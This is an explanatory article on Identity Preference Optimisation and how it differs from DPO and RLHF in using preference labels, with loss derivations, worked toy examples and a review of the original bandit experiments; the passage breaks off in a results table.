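# Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) and training on preferences without preference labels

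## What are preference labels, and how does DPO learn from them?

Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses labelled to show which is better. Azar, Rowland and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) as a correction to Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method from Stanford.

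Developers use both methods late in building an assistant. They first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are responses that a person or a stronger model wrote for it to imitate. Preference training comes after that and teaches qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, calls preference data the "proxy signal" for wishes that nobody can write as a loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

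Collecting preference labels takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to need fewer of them. IPO is often mentioned as one of these ways, alongside methods in which a model competes with itself or grades its own outputs. Whether it belongs in this group depends on what counts as a label and how DPO and IPO use labels.

### A preference pair

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for "wins" and "loses"). In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response advises a polite apology, with a reason and a new date. The other begins "Just say you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. The preference label records which of the two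 responses was preferred, but not why or by how much.

Preferences are harder to judge when they depend on taste. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. People will probably disagree. Azar and colleagues therefore treat a preference as the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would choose one response over the other. A dataset usually records only one rater's choice, not that probability. If 80% of people would favour the first poem, one label in five will favour the second, and the dataset won't show that this is a minority view.

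*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and a human rater supplies the label by picking one. A reward model can replace the rater. This is a network trained on earlier human choices to score any response, and the response with the higher score is labelled as preferred, so the label still depends indirectly on human judgement.

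Third, a general language model can be prompted to act as a judge. It receives the prompt, both responses and a written standard, and outputs its choice. People then write the standard instead of giving individual verdicts, although the judge may well have learned to assess quality from human preference data during its training. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, these labels cost a fraction of what human labels do, but Lambert notes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. For some prompts, a fixed rule can determine the label. For example, a developer can run two programs against the same tests and mark the one that passes as preferred.

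### From choices to scores

A pile of separate choices becomes more useful once each response has a score. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It gives every response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), the reward, and sets the chance that y beats another response y′ at

p(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the polite reply to the professor scores 2 and the curt one scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so roughly 73 raters in 100 should choose the polite reply. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, and Azar and colleagues point out that one can read the reward as an Elo score.

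Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to an older theory of human choice, in which a person perceives each option's true value plus some random error and chooses whichever looks larger at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities follow the sigmoid exactly.

Bradley-Terry places all replies on a single scale, but raters' preferences may not fit one. If a third reply has a score of 0, the curt reply should beat it 73% of the time. The polite reply must then beat it 88% of the time, even if raters comparing those two choose differently. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent those preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the model, along with annotators who want different things.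 Bradley-Terry is still popular, and the two-step procedure below shows how conveniently it turns labels into a training target.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The established way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model already trained on demonstrations and has two steps.

The first is to fit a reward model. Developers often take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make

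−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

as small as possible on average over the preference pairs. When the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, this loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the score of the preferred response above that of its rival.

In the second step the developers train the language model to earn high rewards. The usual name for the model in this role is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. The aim is to maximise

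average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses generated by the policy being trained, π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The number τ (tau) controls how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a larger τ keeps the model closer to the reference policy. Many papers, including the one by Rafailov and colleagues, write β instead of τ.

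Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far from those responses can get high scores for text that no rater saw. Second, the penalty preserves variety in the policy's responses. Without it, the policy may settle on a single high-scoring answer.

Most of the difficulty in RLHF is in this second step. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot pass a gradient from the reward back through the tokens the model sampled. They use reinforcement learning instead, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Throughout training, PPO samples new responses from the policy, scores them and shifts probability towards those that scored well. This requires running the policy, the reference model and the reward model together, plus another network that estimates how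 well a partly written response is likely to score.

### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues removed the second step, and with it the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result: the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty has an exact formula,

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x).

Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert's *Lecture 6* gives the proof line by line. It rearranges the objective into a KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal π is the distribution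 on the right-hand side.

For example, suppose the two replies to the professor are the only ones possible, with the same rewards of 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives the polite reply with probability 0.2 and the curt one with probability 0.8. With τ = 1, the best policy gives the polite reply about 40% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises that to 65%, while raising τ to 5 reduces it to 23%, only slightly above the reference policy's 20%.

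For a real language model the formula is useless as it stands, since Z(x) runs over every text that the model could produce. But one can solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ · log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + τ · log Z(x).

In the toy case with τ = 1, the first term is 0.70 for the polite reply and −0.30 for the curt one, and log Z(x) is 1.30. Adding log Z(x) to each gives the rewards, 2 and 1. Bradley-Terry, however, needs only the difference between the rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same Z(x), which cancels when we subtract. The difference is 0.70 − (−0.30) = 1, which we can calculate without the impossible sum in Z(x).

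The quantity that survives the subtraction, apart from the factor τ, is the log-ratio margin:

h = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

The quantity h measures how much more the trained policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference policy does. Even when h is positive, the preferred response can still be the less likely of the two. In the toy case, h is 1 and the policy still gives the curt reply, the rejected one, 60% of the time, down from 80% under the reference policy.

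Rafailov and colleagues then put τh where the reward model's loss had a difference of rewards. The result is the DPO loss, again averaged over the preference pairs:

L_DPO = −log σ(τh).

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as h rises. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each of the two responses under both the policy and the reference. Lambert's version fits into four lines of code. The model writes no new text during training.

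Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of σ(−τh). The weight starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.05 when τh is 3, and rises to about 0.95 when τh is −3, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

In the DPO paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in single-turn dialogue. It was published when many groups were struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline. Lambert recalls that it took until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings for DPO, and that models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a wave of research.

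As Azar and colleagues restate the equivalence with RLHF, the two objectives share an optimum when Bradley-Terry fits the preferences perfectly and the reward minimises the loss in RLHF's first step. The DPO loss depends only on h, which can grow while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Lambert shows a run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the margin widens even as the preferred response can lose probability. When every label for a pair favours the same response, the KL penalty becomes ineffective, and IPO is designed to fix this problem.

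### How labels are used, and where they come from

The DPO loss, −log σ(τh), takes a prompt, a winner and a loser, and is computed the same way whether a paid annotator or another model picked the winner. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as two steps. The first is to sample pairs of responses from the reference policy and have people label them, and the second is to minimise the loss. They add that in practice one would rather reuse a public preference dataset, which changes the first step but not the second.

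IPO changes DPO's loss function, which determines how training uses preference labels, but it doesn't require a new source of labels. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO can keep the same file of preference pairs, and the switch doesn't reduce the amount of labelling needed.

The same loss can also use labels from other sources. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) keeps IPO's objective but has an AI evaluator estimate the preference probabilities. The method then uses a set of human labels to estimate the evaluator's bias and subtracts it.

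Raheja and Pochhi similarly treat the preference model, the restraint on the policy and the distribution of the data as three independent choices. Their data axis concerns which responses the training set covers and whether the policy generates new ones, so it does not include who does the labelling. Independent choices can still interact. A loss that copes better with noisy or one-sided labels might need fewer labels or work with cheaper ones, but only experiments could establish that.

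The abbreviation "IPO" also refers to two different methods. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) expands it as "identity policy optimisation", a slightly different name for the DeepMind method. Implicit Preference Optimization, from *IPO* by Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), is a labelling method in which the model's own verdicts pick the winners and DPO does the training. The shared abbreviation has led to confusion, because a claim that "IPO" reduces the need for human labels may be accurate for the labelling method but doesn't describe the DeepMind loss.

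## What does IPO change in the objective?

Azar and colleagues released IPO as a preprint in October 2023. They started with an objective more general than the DPO loss and showed that RLHF and DPO both optimise the same version of it. They traced a weakness of DPO to a single function in this objective, and IPO replaces that function.

### The general objective

Take one prompt. The policy π supplies a response y. The opponent y′ comes from the sampling distribution μ (mu), the distribution that produced the responses in the preference dataset. Often μ is simply the reference policy. The aim is to maximise

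average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the same KL penalty as in RLHF. In the first term, Ψ (psi) can be any function that never decreases. It sets how much credit the policy gets for a given probability of winning.

Suppose Ψ is the logit, or log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). It undoes the sigmoid, turning a 50% chance of winning into 0, 73% into 1 and 88% into 2. If Bradley-Terry holds, applying Ψ to the probability that y beats y′ gives the difference in reward, r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents leaves r(y) minus the opponents' average reward. That average is the same whichever y the policy produces, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the objective reduces to the RLHF objective. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF under Bradley-Terry, so it is also a case of the logit version.

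Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, arrive at nearly the same first term from a different question. They ask which measures of a model's quality respect both the raters' preferences and how often the model produces each response. They conclude that only an average of some increasing function of the win probability does so. The preference data do not determine which function to use, so the logit is a choice. They also prove that, under Bradley-Terry and without a KL penalty, every strictly increasing function leads to the same optimum. The choice of Ψ therefore matters when there is a KL penalty or when preferences depart from Bradley-Terry.

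The logit weights gains in win probability unevenly. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. A policy trained on this objective gets more than five times as much credit for the second improvement, even though raters would barely notice it.

### When one response always wins

If every rater prefers y to y′, then q = 1 and log(q / (1 − q)) is infinite. Bradley-Terry can match this preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the best policy divides rewards by τ, but the difference stays infinite, so the best policy gives y′ a probability of zero however large τ is.

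The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it is finite. With two responses and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one half, moving all the probability to one of them incurs a penalty of τ · log 2, or about 0.69τ. An infinite gain outweighs that penalty for any finite τ. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that strengthening the penalty can slow the optimiser's approach to this solution but can't change where it ends up.

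The problem can also occur on pairs where people disagree, because DPO trains on sampled labels and not on the share of people who prefer each response. If 80% of people would prefer y, a single label makes the observed preference either 100% or 0%. Three independent labels all agree 52% of the time, five agree 33% of the time, and ten agree about 11% of the time.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the vast majority of datasets either use a single rater or publish only the aggregated verdict, which leaves one label per pair. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that changing the strength of the KL penalty moves DPO's optimum between the reference policy and a policy that always gives the best response. Their proof requires every preference probability to be strictly between 0 and 1, and they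 note that a dataset with one label per pair may not meet this condition.

RLHF uses the same labels and in theory has the same problem. Azar and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO share an optimum even when Bradley-Terry is false, provided that some finite reward function minimises the reward model's loss. When labels are unanimous, no finite reward function does, so both methods lack a finite optimum for the reward. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so it scores the preferred response only moderately higher. If the difference is 3, the policy in the two-response example gives the winner 95% of the time at τ = 1 and 65% at τ = 5, so the KL penalty still affects the policy.

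DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Stopping DPO training early also limits overfitting, but then the stopping time controls the result instead of τ. Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model by fitting one to the labels, then training the policy to reproduce the differences in reward between responses. Azar and colleagues wanted to keep DPO's single training step, so they changed Ψ.

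### The identity choice

A bounded Ψ keeps the credit for a certain win finite. Many functions would do, and Azar and colleagues chose the simplest, Ψ(q) = q. This is the identity function, from which IPO gets its name. The objective becomes

average win rate of π against μ − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Under IPO, a response that is certain to be preferred is worth 1. Raising the probability that it is preferred from 50% to 60% adds 0.1, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009, so the larger improvement, as judged by raters, counts for more.

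Write a(y) for the average win rate of a single response, the probability that y beats an opponent drawn from μ. Hu and colleagues describe IPO as RLHF with a(y) as the reward. The best policy then follows from the same formula as before:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(a(y)/τ) / Z.

Since a(y) lies between 0 and 1, the ratio of the exponential factors for any two responses is at most exp(1/τ), which is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A large τ therefore keeps the policy near the reference even when preferences are certain.

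IPO's identity function also removes the need to assume Bradley-Terry. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry holds exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the sum is about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no scores can fit all three percentages, however large the network.

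IPO uses each response's average win rate instead of trying to reproduce the percentages. If μ draws the three responses equally often, their average win rates are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, counting a draw against oneself as half a win. Whatever the preferences, the differences from the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first sum to zero, so a policy can match them exactly. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls IPO "preference model free" for this reason.

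IPO still reduces each response to one number, which depends on the responses μ samples as opponents. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each rival, but if μ samples all three equally, A's average win rate is 0.53 and B's is 0.63, because B beats C so often. IPO therefore shifts more probability towards B. If B instead makes up 90% of the sampled responses and A and C 5% each, A has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.52.

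Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this for all possible preferences. For any set of preferences with an overall majority winner, some distribution puts that winner first, and they argue that distributions weighted towards better responses tend to work. They also prove that when preferences follow Bradley-Terry, IPO ranks responses correctly under any sampling distribution, although the distribution can still change how far apart the responses end up. IPO thus drops an assumption about raters but becomes more sensitive to how the data were collected.

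It is unclear whether the identity is the best function to optimise. Zhang and Ranganath used PPO to optimise the identity, log and logit versions of the objective, and found that none was consistently better. However, they did not test the IPO loss.

### From the objective to a loss

One could optimise the identity objective by reinforcement learning, with an estimate of a(y) as the reward. Azar and colleagues instead looked for a loss that works directly on preference pairs, as DPO's does. As in the derivation of DPO, Z cancels when one compares two responses under the best policy, leaving

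h_best(y, y′) = (a(y) − a(y′)) / τ.

Here h(y, y′) is the log-ratio margin, now defined for any two responses. The best policy satisfies this equation for every pair. One can therefore search for it by penalising any policy that does not:

average of [h(y, y′) − (a(y) − a(y′)) / τ]², with y and y′ drawn independently from μ.

The loss is zero for the best policy and cannot be lower.

This loss is not yet usable, since a preference dataset contains no average win rates. Measuring a(y) would take many comparisons between y and different opponents, and the dataset typically has one. Azar and colleagues put the label in its place. Let I(y, y′) be 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if the rater chose y′. The loss becomes

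average of [h(y, y′) − I(y, y′) / τ]².

This substitution works only across the whole distribution of pairs, where the two losses differ by a constant that training can't affect. It looks wrong for a single pair. If two responses are equally good, the margin should be 0, but I is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 0.5.

We can see why by expanding both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the terms without h don't depend on the policy, so any difference that affects the policy must come from the products of h with its target. Let s(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′).

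With the label as the target, the product is s(y) · I − s(y′) · I. For a given y, the label averages a(y) over opponents. For a given y′, it averages 1 − a(y′), because y wins exactly when y′ loses. The product therefore averages to the mean of s(y) · a(y) minus the mean of s(y′) · (1 − a(y′)). Since y and y′ come from the same distribution, one can rename y′ as y in the second mean and combine the two into

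average of s(y) · (2a(y) − 1).

With the difference in win rates as the target, the product is (s(y) − s(y′)) · (a(y) − a(y′)), which expands to s(y) · a(y) + s(y′) · a(y′) − s(y) · a(y′) − s(y′) · a(y). The first two terms have the same average. The two draws are independent, so the average of each mixed term is the average of s times the average of a. The average of a is one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The average of the product is therefore twice the average of s(y) · a(y), minus the average of s(y), which is the same expression as before.

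The proof requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same distribution. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's violates this condition. A developer can still compute the loss on such data, but the proof no longer links the minimum of the loss to the original objective.

There is one simplification left. Each labelled pair can enter the loss in two orders. Taken as (y_w, y_l), it has I = 1 and margin h. Taken as (y_l, y_w), it has I = 0 and margin −h. Azar and colleagues use both orders, which reduces the variance of the estimate:

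½ [(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = h² − h/τ + 1/(2τ²) = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is a constant, so the IPO loss for one preference pair is

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))².

Azar and colleagues write the IPO loss with an extra factor of τ, which doesn't change where the minimum is. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at h = 1/(2τ) and rises beyond that.

### What a single target does to strong and weak preferences

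IPO sets the same target for every pair, whether 55% or 95% of raters prefer the winning reply. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this target is too high for pairs that raters find hard to separate and too low for pairs with an obvious winner.

When a pair has several labels, averaging over them corrects this. Suppose a dataset compares the same two responses many times, and 80% of the labels favour y. The target for h(y, y′) is +1/(2τ) in those records and −1/(2τ) in the rest. The value of h that minimises the average squared error is the average of the targets, 0.3/τ. The original objective gives the same value. If the two responses are sampled equally often, their average win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, and the difference divided by τ is 0.3/τ.

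For the same preference, DPO's optimal margin is the log-odds of 0.8 divided by τ, or 1.39/τ. If a single label for y replaces the many labels, the IPO margin rises from 0.3/τ to 0.5/τ, while the DPO margin rises from 1.39/τ to infinity. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the probability of y goes from 57% to 62% under IPO and from 80% to 100% under DPO. The single label still moves the IPO policy too far, but by a limited amount.

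The complaint about uniform targets is partly valid in practice. If each response appears only once in a dataset, there are no repeated comparisons to average over. Any correction has to come from the network generalizing across similar prompts and responses, which the derivation doesn't cover.

### When the minimum is unique

Azar and colleagues show that if μ gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce, the IPO loss has a single minimum among policies that cover those same responses, with no other local minima where training could get stuck. Without a unique minimum, a loss could be zero at the best policy and also at many bad ones.

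Their proof describes a policy by one adjustable number per response, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The margin h is a difference between logits plus a constant, so the loss is quadratic in the logits. It curves upwards in every direction except that of adding the same amount to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

A counterexample in the paper's appendix shows what can happen without the condition. The reference policy gives each of three responses a probability of one third, but μ draws only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities but doesn't restrict the third. If raters always prefer the first response to the second and τ = 1, the ratio should be about 1.65. The probabilities (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.062, 0.038, 0.90) both approximately satisfy this, but under the second set, 90%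 of the policy's outputs are a response that nobody has rated.

Fisch and colleagues found a similar gap in DPO. When no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, DPO's minima include policies that put almost all their probability on responses outside the dataset. IPO keeps the rejected response's probability from falling to zero relative to the preferred one's, but on such data it doesn't determine how much probability the two receive together.

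Training a language model is closer to the counterexample than to the case the theorem covers. Even if μ is the reference policy, which satisfies the condition in principle, a finite dataset contains a tiny share of the texts the model could write. A neural network also doesn't have a separate logit for every text. Its weights affect all responses at once, so the loss may have more than one minimum in the weights. The theorem shows that the IPO objective is sound given unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, but it doesn't establish what gradient descent will find for a real model.

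Zhang and Ranganath raise a related objection to DPO, IPO and other losses computed on a fixed dataset. Even when such a loss has the same optimum as a win-rate objective, lowering the loss does not guarantee a higher win rate before training reaches that optimum. A training step may improve the margin on the recorded pairs while shifting probability to worse responses outside those pairs.

### Two worked examples

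In small cases one can compute the optimum by hand. Start with two responses, y₁ and y₂, a uniform reference policy and equal sampling, and suppose that raters always prefer y₁. Its average win rate is 0.75, since it beats y₂ every time and ties with itself, and that of y₂ is 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so under IPO

π(y₁) = σ(0.5/τ).

The loss gives the same result because its target for h is 1/(2τ). The probability approaches the reference value of one half as τ grows and approaches 1 as τ approaches zero, whereas DPO gives a probability of 1 at every τ.

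With three responses, the margins depend on each other. Suppose the dataset contains each pair once, in a consistent order: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. Each margin has the target 1/(2τ), but the three can't all reach it because the margin between A and C is the sum of the other two. If those two were both 1/(2τ), the margin between A and C would be 1/τ, twice its target.

By symmetry, the two neighbouring margins are equal. Call them d. The loss is

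2 · (d − 1/(2τ))² + (2d − 1/(2τ))²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives d = 1/(3τ). Neighbouring responses fall short of the target, at 0.33/τ, while A and C overshoot it, at 0.67/τ. With a uniform reference policy, these margins are simply differences in log-probability.

| τ | IPO, two responses | IPO, three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |
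| 0.1 | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.001 |
| DPO at any τ | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

At τ = 0.1, the IPO policy is almost as extreme as DPO's and nearly always picks the same response. Using the identity function therefore does not by itself make a policy cautious, but it lets the developer control how extreme the policy is by adjusting τ.

### The original experiments

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a fixed list of responses without a prompt. The policy consisted of one logit per response. They trained it for 18,000 steps using the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. The results hardly varied between seeds.

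Their first dataset was the three-response order above. DPO converged to always choosing A at every τ they tried. IPO did so only when the penalty was weak, and otherwise converged to a mixed policy, as the calculation predicts.

In another run, one response never won. DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of τ, while under IPO the probability fell gradually as τ decreased. Azar and colleagues consider this case less damaging than a single winner receiving all the probability, but much more common. When there are many possible responses and few labels, many responses will appear once and lose.

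The paper's description of this dataset seems to contain a misprint. It lists only two records, A over B and B over A, but the response whose probability falls is C, and neither loss could change C's logit without a record that includes C. If the missing record is B over C, the reported pattern follows: DPO would drive C's probability to zero, while IPO would set it to about 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1.

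An appendix describes an experiment with 1,000 responses among which raters are indifferent, a uniform reference policy, and 1,000 randomly drawn comparisons. The correct policy is therefore the uniform one. But each response appears in only about two comparisons, so by chance nearly a quarter of the responses lose every comparison they are in, and about as many win every one. DPO fitted these chance results as if they were preferences and reduced the probability of some losing responses to around e^(−57), which is effectively zero. IPO also did badly when τ was small, but at larger τ it stayed close to uniform, while DPO did not.

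The result most relevant to the need for labels is in the same appendix. With 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the correct policy as the data grew, and IPO got there with a fraction of the comparisons that DPO needed, at every τ tested. However, the raters in this experiment had no preferences, so the correct policy was the reference policy itself. Any method that stays closer to the reference will look more efficient on this test, and an untrained policy would have scored perfectly. Showing that a better loss reduces the number of labels needed would require an experiment in which the raters have preferences for the policy to learn.

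A final run, with four responses and partly cyclic preferences, shows that the two losses can also disagree about which response is best. Azar and colleagues conclude that these small experiments prove IPO better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. In *Understanding Learning from Human Preferences*, their summary on Google DeepMind's website, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence more modestly, as performance "on a synthetic example". The experiments do show that τ keeps working under IPO in cases where it fails under DPO. But every policy in them was a short list of independent numbers, and Azar and colleagues left training a language model to future work.

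## How does IPO relate to DPO?

IPO and DPO train on the same preference pairs, keep the policy close to the same reference policy, and reduce each pair to the same number, the log-ratio margin h. They differ in how strongly a pair pushes on the policy at each value of h, a difference of about one line of code. Both losses need a label to determine the sign of h, so IPO by itself does not remove the need for preference labels.

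### The two gradients

Differentiating each loss with respect to h gives

DPO: −τ · σ(−τh)

IPO: 2h − 1/τ.

Training moves h in the direction opposite to the gradient, so a negative gradient raises h and a positive one lowers it. With τ = 1, IPO's target of 1/(2τ) is 0.5, and the gradients are:

| h | DPO gradient | IPO gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.73 | −3 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | 0 |
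| 1 | −0.27 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +5 |

DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training on a single pair keeps widening the margin, though ever more slowly. IPO's gradient is zero at the target margin and changes sign beyond it, so training narrows a margin that has grown too wide.

For badly misranked pairs, the size of DPO's gradient levels off at τ, while IPO's also grows in proportion to the distance from the target. At h = −10 and τ = 1, DPO's gradient is −1 and IPO's is −21. Since h starts at 0, a pair gets that far below zero only if other pairs have pushed the policy the other way, as one would expect if its label is wrong. IPO limits overconfidence in a label, but a wrong label that contradicts the rest of the data has a stronger effect on an IPO policy than on a DPO policy.

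The gradients also differ in overall scale. At τ = 0.1, the first gradient is −0.05 for DPO and −10 for IPO, so a plain gradient step at the same learning rate would be 200 times as large under IPO. The extra factor of τ in the version by Azar and colleagues reduces the ratio to 20. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent size, remove most of the remaining difference.

### A family of losses

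*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats each pair as a classification problem in which h is the score for predicting the winner. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of mistakes, because that loss is a step function and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the step. Classifiers therefore minimise a smoother curve. DPO uses the logistic loss and IPO uses the squared loss. The main part of the loss in SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), another method from 2023, is the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until h reaches a target and is zero after that.

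Tang and colleagues write all of these as f(βh), where f is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as h grows. They also require f to slope downwards at zero, so that training begins by raising h. Their β is τ for DPO and 2τ for IPO. Other choices of f from the classification literature give new preference losses. The truncated quadratic loss is identical to IPO's up to the target and flat after it. The Savage loss levels off when a pair is badly misranked, which makes it robust to outliers. It isn't convex, because it levels off at both ends, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses.

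Tang and colleagues also reran the three-response test by Azar and colleagues with the whole family of losses. Losses whose slope never reaches zero, such as the logistic, kept raising the winner's probability at any β, while the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses stopped raising it. Tang and colleagues add that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice because people's preferences are almost never unanimous. Raters do disagree, but a dataset with one label per pair doesn't record their disagreement, so every preference in it looks unanimous.

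Close to h = 0, the smooth losses are nearly the same. Each is approximately a parabola, with one term that rewards a larger h and another that penalises h². For IPO the parabola is exact. For DPO it is

log 2 − τh/2 + τ²h²/8,

which has its minimum at h = 2/τ, four times IPO's target. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with a quarter of the τ, and a comparison at equal τ sets a weak penalty against a strong one. The approximation is good until τh reaches about 1, where the parabola's slope is −0.25τ and the true slope is −0.27τ. At τh = 2 the parabola is flat, but DPO's loss is still falling.

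Tang and colleagues saw this difference in strength when they trained summarisation models and scored them with an 11-billion-parameter preference judge. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a β of about 1, while most of the others did best at about 10. At high β, the same two losses kept the policy closest to the reference. The truncated loss behaved much like the squared loss even though it never narrows a wide margin. This suggests that, on these models, no longer widening the margin once it was large enough mattered more than narrowing it when it was too large.

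### Which responses each method promotes

IPO's best policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(a(y)/τ), where a(y) is the response's average win rate. The ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability therefore increases with its average win rate. DPO uses Bradley-Terry scores and log-odds, but ranks responses by this ratio in the same order if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same sampling distribution.

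To see why, let r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the score that DPO implicitly gives a response. Take two responses that raters compare many times, let p be the share who prefer y to y′, and let d = r(y) − r(y′). The average DPO loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

Its derivative with respect to r(y) is σ(d) − p, the predicted win probability minus the observed one. At the minimum, these errors must cancel out across all of y's opponents, which gives

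average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = a(y).

The fitted scores thus reproduce each response's average win rate, although they may get every individual percentage wrong. The left-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every response because all of them are compared with the same opponents. A response with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher score.

The argument requires only that some finite set of scores minimises the loss, not that Bradley-Terry is true. RLHF has the same optimum as DPO under the same condition, so it also promotes responses in this order.

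The methods still differ in how much they promote each response, so their final policies can favour different responses. Suppose the reference policy produces A twice as often as B, and that at some τ DPO multiplies B's odds against A by 2.3 and IPO multiplies them by 1.2. Both methods raise B's odds, but only DPO's final policy produces B more often than A.

### The four-response example

In their last experiment, Azar and colleagues report that the two methods choose different responses. The experiment has four responses and a uniform reference policy, and the preferences among the first three responses form a cycle. Each row below gives the probability that one response beats each of the four, with 0.5 for a response against itself.

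| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
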